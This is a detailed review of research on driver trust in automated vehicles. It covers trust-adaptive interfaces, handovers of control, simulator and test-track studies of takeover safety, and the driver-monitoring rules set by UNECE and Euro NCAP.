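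It also suggests that the thermal images helped because they gave people evidence about the particular building, so people could choose light armour when it was safe. A car's display could similarly show the driver that the car has lost the lane markings at the cones. The driver could then act on that fact without first developing the right general level of trust.

Akash and colleagues point out that their policies sometimes changed the transparency level from one building to the next, but that they had fitted the model to data from people who saw only one level per mission. The model therefore did not include any effect of changing the level.

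### Changing who drives

None of these experiments changed the level of automation in response to trust, although the programme behind the Level 3 study aimed to do so. The Automotive Research Center's project *Modeling Bi-Directional Trust in Semi-Autonomy for Improved System Performance* (2017–2020) set out to predict when a driver would take or give up control and when the vehicle should. The second prediction required a measure of how far the vehicle could trust the driver.

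*Improving Collaboration Between Drivers and Automated Vehicles with Trust Processing Methods*, Azevedo Sa's doctoral dissertation from the same research, presents a complete method for reducing miscalibration but describes trust-based task allocation as an open problem. As a step towards solving it, the dissertation models trust in an agent, human or robot, as the probability that the agent will succeed at a given task. A system can then compare the expected results of giving the task to the human or to the robot.

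Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car has a 10% chance of getting through the roadworks without trouble. The driver has a 95% chance if already watching the road, but only 60% if the takeover request interrupts a film. The driver should take over in both cases, but is eight times as likely to have trouble after being interrupted. These chances depend on the driver's ability at that moment, and trust in the car is at best a clue to that ability. A system that changes the level of automation would therefore need to estimate readiness as well as trust.

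Other projects have built the parts of an adaptive system without testing its effect on drivers. In *Adaptive Driving Assistant Model (ADAM) for Advising Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for example, nine men aged 18 to 22 drove a Tesla Model X around the same loop three times, once by hand, once with Autopilot and once in whichever mode they chose. Models based on the vehicle's data predicted their trust with 80% accuracy. A second set of models combined trust with speed, road conditions and distraction to select spoken advice with 90 to 95% accuracy, but drivers might still ignore that advice.

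In *Toward Trust-calibrated Customized Vehicle Automation*, Liu (2022) used people's trust ratings to adjust an automated lane-changing policy, then measured how accurately the adjusted policy predicted actions in trips it had not been trained on. Accurate predictions do not establish that the policy would improve the calibration of a driver's trust. Testing that would require a new drive in which the policy controls the car.

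### Results by outcome

The table separates changes in trust from changes in calibration, and takeovers from safety. A dash means either that the study's abstract gives no result for that outcome (Azevedo-Sa et al., Lee and colleagues, Kowalski) or that the study reports no measure of it (Sheng and colleagues, Akash and colleagues).

| Study | Trigger | Lever | Calibration result | Workload result | Safety result |
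|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azevedo-Sa et al. | Detected overtrust or undertrust | Encouraging or warning messages | Average period of miscalibration about 40% shorter | — | — |
| Lee and colleagues | Trust at road events | Driving style | — | — | — (fewer takeovers) |
| Kowalski | Trust reported with a slider | Speed | — (no significant difference in trust from fixed speed) | — | — |
| Sheng and colleagues (route fixed before the drive) | Trust predicted from other people's data | Route | — (trust generally higher) | — | — (fewer takeovers from a car that never failed) |
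| Akash and colleagues (not driving) | Trust and workload inferred from decisions and response times | Information shown with advice | — (decision scores between fixed low and fixed high transparency) | Response times, used as a sign of workload, between fixed low and fixed high transparency | — |

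## Driving experiments in which the trigger is the situation or the driver's state

The trust-adaptive experiments did not change the level of automation, so the closest evidence on how such changes affect drivers comes from systems that respond to danger, distraction or drowsiness. Some of this evidence comes from Inagaki, who studied adaptive cruise control and lane keeping after working with Moray on machines that take over decisions when time is short.

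### Relying on a braking alert

In *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005) tested 20 students in a simulator with adaptive cruise control for slow, heavy traffic. The system could brake gently, but not hard enough if the vehicle ahead braked sharply. In that case, it issued an alert for the driver to brake.

Each student did 17 trials of about three minutes. The first three had no alert and the next seven had a correct one. The alert failed in the eleventh trial, and again in the twelfth for half the students. The table gives the average time students took to brake.

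| Trial | All 20 students | The 10 whose alert failed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert was available (trial 3) | 1.62 s | 1.59 s |
| Correct alert (trial 10) | 1.29 s | 1.33 s |
| First failure (trial 11) | 2.63 s | 3.25 s |
| Second failure (trial 12) | — | 1.73 s |

Students braked a third of a second sooner with the working alert than with no alert, though some of that gain may have come from practice. When the alert failed, they braked a second later than they had with no alert, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time.

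The failure made students more careful for a while. Before the failure, 15 of 27 recorded comments suggested that students were relying on the alert to judge the situation. Afterwards, 6 of 28 did. But ratings of the alert soon recovered, and Inagaki and colleagues concluded that one failure would not keep drivers vigilant for long.

The ratings are weaker evidence of trust than the braking times are of reliance. One of the two trust questions was about the alert's timing, rated from 1 (too late) to 7 (too early). The best answer was 4, so a higher score did not always mean more trust.

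### When the car should brake without consent

If drivers stop watching because an alert usually works, the car may need to brake by itself. Inagaki and colleagues compared three designs in a computer simulation with no human drivers. The simulated driver's vigilance fell one level after ten smooth cruise-control events in a row and rose one level after an alarmingly close approach. Once vigilance reached the lowest level, the driver ignored alerts for the rest of the trip.

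After 100 events, the vehicle ahead braked hard from 100 km/h. The table shows collisions in 5,000 runs when 10% of the earlier events had been alarming.

| Design | 80 m gap | 50 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Alert, then automatic emergency braking if the driver has not responded after 2 seconds | 0 | 1,280 |
| Alert and automatic emergency braking together | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 50 metres, braking after the two-second wait seems to prevent almost no collisions, but it would make them much less severe. The published speeds and braking rates imply that a car that waits needs a gap of about 51 metres to avoid a collision. With 50 metres, it would hit the vehicle ahead at roughly 11 km/h. If the car only gave an alert and the driver never braked, the difference in speed at impact would be about 50 km/h.

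An automatic brake could also make drivers less careful. When the simulated driver needed 20 smooth events to become less vigilant, the alert-only design had 19 collisions at 50 metres, compared with 1,280 for the delayed-braking design with a driver who needed only 10. Inagaki and colleagues use this comparison to warn that a backup brake could reduce safety if drivers relaxed because of it. However, the size of the effect depends on how quickly drivers relax, which the researchers chose themselves.

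Immediate braking prevented every collision, regardless of the driver's state. But the simulation had no false alarms. With false alarms included, the best design would also depend on how often the car made unnecessary emergency stops and how close the traffic behind was.

The case for letting automation act without consent is stronger in cars than in airliners. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, notes that an aircraft's most urgent ground-collision warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before the potential collision, while a car may give only a few seconds' notice. Car drivers also have much less training than pilots.

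### Handing the steering back

Returning control to the driver raises the opposite problem, because the system must confirm that the driver is ready to take it. Inagaki experienced this on an expressway near Tokyo, in a car that returned the steering to drivers who seemed inactive. He was acting as a very tense driver, holding the wheel tightly, and did not catch the car's voice message. At the next gentle curve he expected the car to steer, but it went straight across the lane boundary.

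The system had judged from the force on the steering wheel that the driver was not taking part in the driving. This trigger was wrong, because he was, if anything, trying too hard. This was one incident with a researcher acting a role, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

Inagaki describes several ways a car could return steering to the driver. It could remark that the driver seems bored, which a drowsy driver may not notice. It could ask whether the driver wants to steer, but would have to keep steering if no answer came. It could announce that it will hand over steering in a few seconds unless the driver objects, as in the expressway incident. It could also tell the driver only after the handover, or not at all.

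If the car treats silence as consent, it will hand the steering to drivers who missed the message, so a veto protects only those who were listening.

### Weighing whether to request a takeover

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) presents a method for Level 3 and 4 cars to decide whether to hand control to the driver. The car forecasts the road and the driver's state a few steps ahead, then calculates expected scores for automated and manual driving. When the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, it requests a takeover if manual driving has the higher score and makes an emergency stop otherwise.

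In their simulation, a crash scored −100 and a skid −10. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the car has a 20% chance of skidding if it keeps driving, which gives an expected score of −2. If the driver took over, an attentive one would get through safely, but a distracted one would have a 10% chance of crashing. If p is the probability that the driver is distracted, a takeover has an expected score of −10p, so the car should request one only if p is below 20%.

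The simulated car estimated distraction from blinks. A distracted driver was seven times as likely as an attentive one to blink three times in one time interval. If the probability that the driver was distracted was 10% beforehand, three blinks would raise it to 44%, and in this example the car should keep driving.

Ríos Insua and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times on roads with rocks and puddles. Every crash happened with a distracted driver in control, and they attribute the crashes to human error, not to the self-driving features. This result is largely due to how the simulation was set up. The car could not hit a rock in automated mode because it detected every rock three cells ahead, moved at most three cells at a time and could stop at once. The control rules also allowed a driver who was up to 90% likely to be distracted to take over, as long as the car gave a warning.

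The car had far fewer crashes and skids when the researchers made it slower to request takeovers and quicker to take control back. But a car cannot always avoid requesting a takeover. Ríos Insua and colleagues call this a fundamental dilemma, because the car needs the driver most in risky situations, where a distracted driver can do the most harm.

They also propose that the car score each takeover and use the driver's record in later decisions. Such a record could be more useful than an estimate of trust for deciding who should drive, because it measures what the driver can do.

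### MEDIATOR and ADAS&ME

The European project MEDIATOR (2019–2023) built a system to judge whether the driver or the automation was fitter to drive. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes three road studies. In the largest, 50 people in Sweden tried the full system and a simpler version on an 82 km route. A professional drove from a second set of controls while participants behaved as if the car were automated.

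The car had three automated modes. The first required constant supervision, the second let participants look away if they could take over within seconds, and the third let them sleep. The full system showed how long the current mode would last, explained why participants needed to take over, and suggested a higher level of automation when one became available. It also warned participants who had looked away from the road for too long. An experimenter triggered the drowsiness warnings, using participants' ratings of their own sleepiness.

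| Measure | Simpler version | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Time distracted while supervising | 1.12% | 0.67% |
| Longest distraction while supervising | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompts needed to move from the second mode to the first | 21 | 8 |
| Prompts needed to move from the first mode to manual | 40 | 32 |

The first four rows give medians, and the two distraction measures start only after the driver has used up an allowance of about two seconds for looking away. The last two rows count how often an experimenter had to tell a participant to change mode, in a group of just over 40. The published table gives the wrong scenario numbers for these two mode changes, so the last two rows here go by the modes it names instead.

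The full system reduced distraction, but either the warnings or the constant display of the remaining time could have caused this. Participants also responded better to its takeover requests, perhaps partly because they changed mode with a lever rather than the touchscreen used in the simpler system. Missing a request was harmless because the professional was driving throughout.

Both versions changed automation level at the same planned points on the route, so the results compare ways of announcing a change. They do not show whether drivers would have been safer at a fixed level, which matters to a designer deciding whether a car should change level at all.

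Drowsiness did not differ between the versions. When the car woke participants from the sleep mode, their drowsiness ratings fell by an average of 0.57 points on a nine-point scale. However, drowsiness had begun to fall before the alert, as the car approached a city and the traffic got denser.

The project's simulator studies found high acceptance. *Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, by Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues, reports that in one study 88% of participants intended to use the system in future cars and average trust was 5.5 out of 7. In another study, on fatigue, drivers who played a spoken and visual trivia game while supervising the car kept better situation awareness than those who did not, but measures of fatigue were no different. The game did not change the level of automation.

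ADAS&ME, which ran from 2016 to 2020, covered more kinds of vehicle. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a system for monitoring drivers and riders at automation Levels 1 to 4, with tests planned on two cars, a truck, a bus and two powered two-wheelers. Diederichs, Knauss and colleagues describe its adaptive interface, which supports changes of control according to the driver's state in seven use cases. These accounts cover the project's design and are not evidence that drivers took over better.

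Another European project, HADRIAN, demonstrated its designs in three vehicles with 32 participants. According to its CORDIS summary, interfaces that adapt to the driver can increase safety, acceptance and trust during changes of control. The summary does not give the size of these increases, and more trust is an improvement only for drivers who trusted the automation too little.

### Mode confusion and annoyance

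Each extra level gives the driver another set of duties to remember. In the Swedish study, Fiorentino and colleagues asked participants which tasks each mode required and which activities it allowed, such as reading or sleeping. Participants were much less likely to answer correctly about the two higher modes than about manual driving. With the full system, they felt better informed about when their duties would change than with the simpler version, but they understood those duties no better.

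The symbols caused some of the confusion. Participants were unsure whether a crossed-out steering wheel meant that the function was already off, that they should turn it off, or that they should take their hands off the wheel. Thirteen people could not tell how urgent a takeover request was with the simpler version, and eight could not with the full system.

Two systems with similar names can behave differently. Inagaki points out that high-speed adaptive cruise control stays active when it no longer detects the vehicle ahead, while a low-speed version may go into standby. A driver used to the high-speed version could wrongly expect the low-speed one to keep controlling the speed.

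Warnings can irritate drivers even when they work. Sixteen participants in Sweden found the vibrating seat belt effective, but five found it uncomfortable and slightly alarming. Nine disliked a seat cushion that inflated to make them sit up, and three found the distraction warnings stressful. The warnings could arrive several seconds late, which made them hard to understand. In a third MEDIATOR study, with seven professional drivers in a real Level 2 car, the distraction warning was too sensitive.

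Average ratings can hide groups who find a system harder to use. In Sweden, the older participants were, the higher they rated the full system's workload compared with the simpler version's, and the less likely they were to prefer the full system. But in the simulator study, older people gave slightly more positive ratings. A designer therefore could not safely use age to decide who should get the more elaborate version.

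### Changes the car imposes and changes the driver chooses

Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 studies, six of them on cars. Performance tended to be better when the system controlled changes in the level of automation, while situation awareness and trust tended to be higher when the person did. The results for workload conflicted. The review describes patterns across several industries and does not combine the results statistically, so it does not show how large these differences would be in a car.

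Drivers who set the level of automation themselves tend to change it as little as possible, and may be too busy to notice that they need help. But a car that makes too many changes for them can disrupt what they are doing.

As a compromise, MEDIATOR's system suggested a higher level and the participant made the change. When the second mode became available on the motorway, the experimenter had to prompt 7 of 44 people who received a suggestion, compared with 22 who saw only an icon. Clamann's gauge-watching experiment also favoured suggestions over imposed changes.

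Suggestions worked less well when people were distracted. When the car suggested automated driving while participants were trying to silence a loud alarm on a touchscreen, 24 of 42 needed a prompt. This change started from manual driving, so the two situations are not strictly comparable. Still, drivers who are too busy to watch the road may also be unable to accept a suggestion to switch to automated driving.

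The car also switched into the sleep mode, and later back to the second mode, without asking. Participants generally said they felt safe during the switch back, but they did not have to start driving or even watch the road, so their answers provide little evidence of how they would react if the car suddenly handed them the steering.

### If trust were the trigger

An estimate of trust would add little in an emergency that the car can handle alone. In the simulation, immediate braking worked however vigilant the driver was. The estimate could be more useful when the car needs the driver's help and there is still time to request it. The students' late braking fits Jeevanandam and Jain's suggestion to give overtrusting drivers more notice.

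In the expressway incident, a wrong guess about the driver created a danger on an easy stretch of road, which is a reason not to hand back the steering just because estimated trust is high. Errors about trust would be harder to detect than errors about attention, which researchers can check against video of the driver's eyes. Even a correct estimate of trust would not show that the driver was ready to steer.

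Experiments with other triggers cannot settle how a trust trigger would work, because changing the level of automation can itself change trust. A driver who already doubts the car may take the return of the steering as proof that the car cannot cope. Their trust would then fall further, and the system might give them still more of the driving. A car that responded only to roadworks could also lower the driver's trust, but this would not cause another change of level.

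A direct test could pair participants in a simulator. One driver's estimated trust would trigger changes in automation level, and the other driver would get the same changes at the same points on the route, regardless of their own trust. Both would have equal practice at manual driving and equal disruption. If the drivers whose own trust triggered the changes made better takeovers, the likely reason would be that the changes matched their trust.

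## Simulator evidence on whether better calibrated trust makes takeovers safer

The safety case for adapting a car to the driver's trust depends on whether drivers with better calibrated trust take over more safely. Researchers can test this without an adaptive car, by changing what drivers believe about the automation or by comparing their trust with how they drive. They can also use experiments on ordinary automation to measure how well drivers calibrate their trust without help. If drivers do this quickly, an adaptive system can help them less.

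### Calibration without help

Two simulator experiments tracked people's trust during their first drive in an automated car on a motorway. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove, and filled in a trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7, each time the car overtook another vehicle. In the first experiment, with 31 people, trust dipped after a takeover request and then recovered. For 16 of them the automation also malfunctioned, and the car gave an alert, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after the car overtook one more vehicle. Trust fell again after a second takeover request near the end, and had not recovered by the last questionnaire.

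It is hard to say whether the quick recovery of trust after the malfunction was good calibration. A malfunction that ends with the car safely parked is evidence that the automation can fail, but also that it fails without causing harm. The researchers set no standard for how much trust such a car deserves. The averages may also hide the differences that other researchers found when they sorted drivers into trust profiles.

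The second experiment, with 47 people, tested the effect of advance information. The researchers told some participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could cause a malfunction, and let them experience one during practice. When the malfunction came in the main drive, trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who knew about it and from 5.60 to 5.13 among those who did not. The groups had only 12 and 11 people, and the researchers tested each drop separately and did not test whether the two drops differed. Both groups ended the drive at about 5.9.

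If the information led drivers to expect failures, their steady trust was a sign of good calibration, because a failure gave them no reason to trust the automation less. An adaptive car programmed to assume that trust falls after every failure would underestimate these drivers' trust.

Trust from a first drive may not last, either. Qu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* that trust rose during short-term use but had dropped four months later.

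### Ratings after the event, decisions before it

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* appears to show much faster calibration. Its 42 participants, all students, watched 30 short videos of an automated car in each of three online sessions. The researchers used the first ten videos of every session to create overtrust or undertrust. Half the participants saw the car succeed in all ten, and the other half saw it fail in all ten. In the next 20 videos the car failed once, four times or six times, for an accuracy of 95%, 80% or 70%.

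Trust ratings adjusted within about two videos after the run of successes and within about four after the run of failures. In the 70% session, for example, the undertrusting group's average rating rose from 1.6 to 3.3 out of 7 after one more video. Over the 20 videos, ratings were higher when the car was more accurate, and the average across all six questions did not depend significantly on how the session had begun.

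However, participants gave each rating right after seeing whether the car succeeded, and some questions were about that particular event, such as whether the car had made an unsafe judgement. Ratings dropped sharply after a failure and rose again after the next success. Suppose people give a rating of 5.5 after every success and 2 after every failure, and learn nothing about the car's overall accuracy. Their average would be 5.33 at 95% accuracy, 4.80 at 80% and 4.45 at 70%. The averages would follow accuracy even though nobody had calibrated their trust. The first ten videos did still affect answers to the question that asked most directly about trust in the automation.

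Each video in the study paused for nine seconds before the outcome, and participants said whether they would like to take over, which required them to predict what the car would do. As a behavioural measure, the researchers counted how often these answers matched the outcome. The match rate did not differ significantly between accuracy levels, but it was higher for participants who had begun with ten successes. The higher rate does not necessarily reflect skill, because someone who never asked to take over would match 95% of the outcomes in the 95% session.

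These answers came from a survey rather than from driving, but their timing was realistic, because a driver approaching roadworks also has to decide before finding out whether the car can cope. They suggest that people quickly recognise how well a car has just done, but that their earlier trust still affects what they expect it to do next.

### When the automation improves

Trust can also fail to rise when automation becomes more reliable. In two online experiments, participants judged whether a grid of squares contained more blue or more orange. An automated aid gave them a recommendation. The first experiment had 98 participants. For one group, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Trust declined in both groups. In the second experiment, 49 people began with an aid that was 70% reliable. Their trust rose as the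 aid improved, then levelled off.

The researchers suggest that an aid that starts at chance level may damage trust too badly for it to recover. Alternatively, people may not have noticed the improvement, because the colours differed by only 51 to 49 and participants never learned which answers were right. The comparison between the two starting levels is imperfect, because the group whose aid started at 70% trusted it less in the first block than the group whose aid started at 50%.

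In the group whose trust was falling, accuracy on the task still rose with the aid's reliability, so people were probably still following some of its advice. Better performance therefore did not require higher trust. In a car, a driver who gives up on the automation after a bad first week might still distrust it after a software update. But drivers get more feedback than these participants did, because they can see whether the car stays in its lane.

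### Trust and reaction time

Drivers calibrate their trust imperfectly without help, so an adaptive system could improve their calibration. Whether that would make takeovers safer depends on how trust affects driving. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) examined this with 26 students in a simulated Level 3 car. The students searched for targets on a tablet until the car requested a takeover. It did so for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian, always in that order.

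Participants with more trust found more targets per second (r = 0.431), and trust was associated with about 19% of the variation in side-task performance. The published p-value is below 0.001, probably because the calculation counted each person's four drives as separate people. For 26 independent people, it would be about 0.03. The direction of the result fits earlier work by Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019). *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* found that giving drivers more information increased their trust and improved their performance on a side task.

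Reaction time, measured from the request to the first use of the steering wheel or pedals, did not differ significantly between participants with high and low initial trust. This is weak evidence that trust is harmless. With about 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a half-second difference. Trust also rose more in the low-trust group during the session, which made the groups more alike. All participants had practised a takeover, and the researchers had told them to resume control as quickly as possible, which probably reduced any effect of trust.

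The study uses a confidence interval, from 0.21 seconds faster to 0.47 seconds slower, to limit the possible delay, but this interval does not limit how much trust might slow a driver down. It compares the fourth takeover with the first, not high-trust drivers with low-trust ones, so it combines the effects of practice, fatigue and the difference between a pedestrian and a broken-down vehicle.

The study also describes its participants' trust as "calibrated" without comparing it with what the car could do. Trust rose over several successful takeovers and then levelled off, a pattern that could reflect either calibration or overtrust.

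*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* pooled mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. Combining many small experiments can give a more precise estimate of reaction time. The averages can show which experimental conditions make drivers slower, but not whether the more trusting drivers within a condition were slower than the others, or whether anyone took over safely.

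### Why a fast reaction can end in a crash

Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) when each requests a takeover 150 metres before a stationary obstacle. The first driver touches the steering wheel after one second but brakes only after three. The second driver does nothing for two seconds, then brakes. Both cars decelerate at 6 metres per second squared and need 75 metres to stop.

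The first driver starts braking 60 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 48 km/h. The second starts braking 90 metres away and stops 15 metres short. If a study measures the time to the first control input, the first driver gets the better score despite crashing.

Experiments have similarly found that drivers can be slower to take control without being slower to avoid a collision. In one, drivers who could see less of the road while the automation was on took longer to resume control, but they began to avoid the collision at about the same time as drivers who could see more.

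Collisions are the most direct measure of safety, but they are rare unless researchers make the event very difficult, and counting them doesn't distinguish a near miss from an easy stop. Time to collision is more sensitive. It is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and researchers usually report the lowest value during the event. In the example, this is zero for the first driver and about 2.2 seconds for the second.

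A takeover can be dangerous even when the time to collision is long, because a driver who swerves well clear of the cones may enter the path of a lorry in the next lane. Researchers therefore also need to measure steering quality, such as how smoothly the driver steers and how far the car strays from its lane. *From Overtrust to Distrust* suggests such measures for future studies and acknowledges that reaction time is a poor indicator of how well the driver controls the car.

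### Trust after silent failures

The title of a study by Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, suggests that it makes the missing comparison. In their simulator, a Level 3 car followed another vehicle at a safe distance, then began to drive too close to it. Each participant did four drives, with and without a visual warning to brake, in light and heavy traffic. The researchers analysed data from 50 of the 72 participants, excluding those with invalid sessions.

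Warnings had the largest effect on trust. In light traffic, average trust was 4.96 out of 7 with a warning and 3.89 without one. Partial eta-squared, the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains after the other factors' effects are removed, was 0.375 for warnings and 0.086 for traffic. Every participant experienced all the conditions in a varied order, so the warnings very likely caused the difference in trust.

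Trust was also lower after the four drives than before. The share of participants who agreed they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28%. Answers to 10 of the 12 questions changed by a statistically significant amount. For eight of these 10, the effect size r was between −0.49 and −0.74, which is moderate to large. The published effect sizes for the other two are zero, which is hard to reconcile with their p-values of 0.013 and 0.046.

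Lower trust is a reasonable response to a car that failed in every test drive, but participants may have generalised too far. Agreement that they would let the automation drive in bad weather fell from about 40% to about 10%, even though the experiment varied only warnings and traffic. No group had a car that worked properly throughout, so the simulator itself could have caused some of the decline.

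Correa-Jullian and colleagues show that failures and warnings change trust. Despite the paper's title, they leave comparing trust with safety measures such as reaction times, crash rates and hard braking to future work.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

The strongest association between trust and crashes comes from a test track. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed 76 drivers from two of the three experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Each driver supervised a car that appeared to steer itself and control its own speed, while a safety driver in the back could operate it. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a car-shaped balloon or a rubbish bag about three seconds away. The test car did not brake or warn the driver.

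Afterwards, participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the conflict. The table leaves out four people with intermediate ratings, none of whom crashed. Times are medians and show how long before the car reached the object people responded, so a larger number means an earlier response.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.57 s before | 7.34 s before |
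| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.23 s before | 2.40 s before |
| Start of steering | 1.10 s before | 1.91 s before |
| Crashes | 21 | 0 |

Drivers in the two groups showed surprise at about the same time, but those with high trust acted later. At the test car's maximum speed of 70 km/h, the car would travel about 16 metres further before they steered. Measuring only how quickly drivers noticed something unusual would not have revealed this danger.

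A simple attention alarm might have missed it too, because all but one of the drivers were looking at the road throughout the last two seconds. In a case like this, an estimate of trust could give a car information that the driver's current gaze cannot. But a record of earlier gaze might also provide it. According to a related analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, about 70% of the drivers who crashed had given little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour.

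Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either, as they started steering no earlier than drivers who did not have to.

Telling drivers about the car's limits was not enough to prevent overtrust. The researchers told every participant to intervene when necessary and gave objects in the lane as an example, and 60 of the 76 received detailed classroom training. Yet almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. A general message about limitations from an adaptive car might fail in the same way.

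Participants rated their trust after they knew what had happened, which is a serious weakness. Someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may explain it by saying they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not proof that trust caused the crashes. Asking during the drive would avoid the problem but could interfere with the driving, as *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) points out.

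Trust was also far from a complete explanation of who avoided the object, since 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust did so. Even with every trust rating available in advance, a car that warned all high-trust drivers would have warned more people who did not need it than people who did.

### Changing trust on purpose

An experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues cite in support of their result comes closer to showing cause and effect. Its researchers gave 40 people introductory information designed either to promote or to lower their trust in a simulated Level 3 car. The information changed reported trust by a moderate amount. During a 17-minute motorway drive, participants in the trust-promoted group looked less at the road and more at a side task. In the one critical situation, where they had to take over to avoid a collision, they differed from the trust-lowered group in several ways:

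- They took over 1.15 seconds later on average, in which time a car at 108 km/h travels about 35 metres.
- Their lowest time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter on average.
- Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would put all six collisions in the same group about 2% of the time. The three measures also agree, which makes the result more convincing than a difference in reaction time alone. The trust-promoted group had 3.65 to 5 times the odds of overruling the automation in two situations where a takeover was optional, which is puzzling because higher trust would normally make people intervene less.

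If the researchers assigned the information at random, the experiment supports the conclusion that the information caused the later takeovers. It gives weaker support to the claim that trust was the reason, because the information could also have changed what participants thought their job was or how soon they expected something to go wrong, and either could have affected how closely they watched the road. Experiments that vary the car's reliability have a similar problem. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* that reliability promotes trust but may also impair monitoring, so a late takeover from a reliable car need not be due to trust.

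The experiments' designs may explain why *From Overtrust to Distrust* found no such effect. The students in that later study had practised a takeover and knew they should respond as fast as possible, and the researchers did not try to change their trust. Trust may matter less when drivers have practised taking over and the car always signals when they need to do so.

### Less trust or better calibrated trust

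The experiment with introductory information compared higher and lower trust rather than good and poor calibration. Its one critical situation required the driver to take over, so a driver with no trust in the car would have done very well.

The test-track study is slightly closer to a test of calibration, because its trust question was about that specific conflict. The automation could not handle the object, so drivers who reported low trust were right. But they may also have trusted the car too little during the 30 uneventful minutes beforehand, and a single rating after the conflict cannot show whether they did.

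If less trust is always safer, the car could warn all drivers all the time without estimating their trust. Adapting to trust is useful only if drivers can trust the car where it works and doubt it where it doesn't, and if this gives better results than doubting it everywhere.

A simulator experiment could test this by randomly assigning drivers to three groups, all using a car that drives well on open road but poorly at roadworks. The researchers would tell the first group that the car is very capable, the second that it often makes mistakes, and the third where it works and where it does not. If the third group got through the roadworks as safely as the second but took over less often on the open road, better calibration would have provided a benefit that lower trust did not. A fourth group could use the system that shortened periods of miscalibrated trust by about 40%, with the same measures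 of collisions, time to collision and steering.

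## Evidence from cars on the road

Carmakers already sell Level 2 cars that respond to signs of inattention. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, steers and controls speed on mapped motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, and its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the system checks that the driver is watching the road.

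### From a reminder to a lockout

In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road ahead for five seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the chime sounds three seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 10 km/h or a complete stop.

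The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes vehicle rules that many countries apply. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets minimum requirements for Level 2 systems, including that they monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the latest times at which a car travelling faster than 10 km/h must act if the driver does not respond. The times run from the moment the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

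| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request | 8 s | 15 s or 20 s |
| Instruction to take control | 13 s | — |
| Start of an automatic safe stop | 18 s | 25 s or 30 s |

At 108 km/h, a driver who never looked up could travel 540 metres before the car began to stop. Stopping the car avoids leaving the steering to someone who has ignored every warning. If inattention causes more than one of these stops, the car must lock the driver out of the system until the driver restarts the car. The car must not begin a lane change while it is warning an inattentive driver.

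### Watching the driver's eyes instead of estimating trust

UNECE recognises the problem of overtrust in the introduction to its regulation, noting that the better a system works, the more likely drivers are to trust it and to supervise it less over time. But the requirements rely on monitoring the driver's hands and eyes, and UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving.

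Suppose two drivers look down for five seconds. One trusts the car completely, and the other distrusts it but has dropped a water bottle. Both get the same warning. A car with an accurate estimate of trust could warn the first driver after three seconds instead of five. It could also alert a driver who was watching the road but expected the car to act, like those who crashed on the test track. With an inaccurate estimate, it would give those extra warnings to the wrong drivers.

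Safety ratings encourage carmakers to monitor drivers more strictly. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, awards points for detecting distraction, phone use, impairment, sleep and unresponsiveness, but not for detecting trust. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds. Short distraction means repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds, although carmakers may use other ways of detecting it.

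Carmakers earn points if the car warns a distracted driver, and also if it responds to the distraction by making its collision and lane support more sensitive. The added sensitivity compensates for the distraction instead of reducing it.

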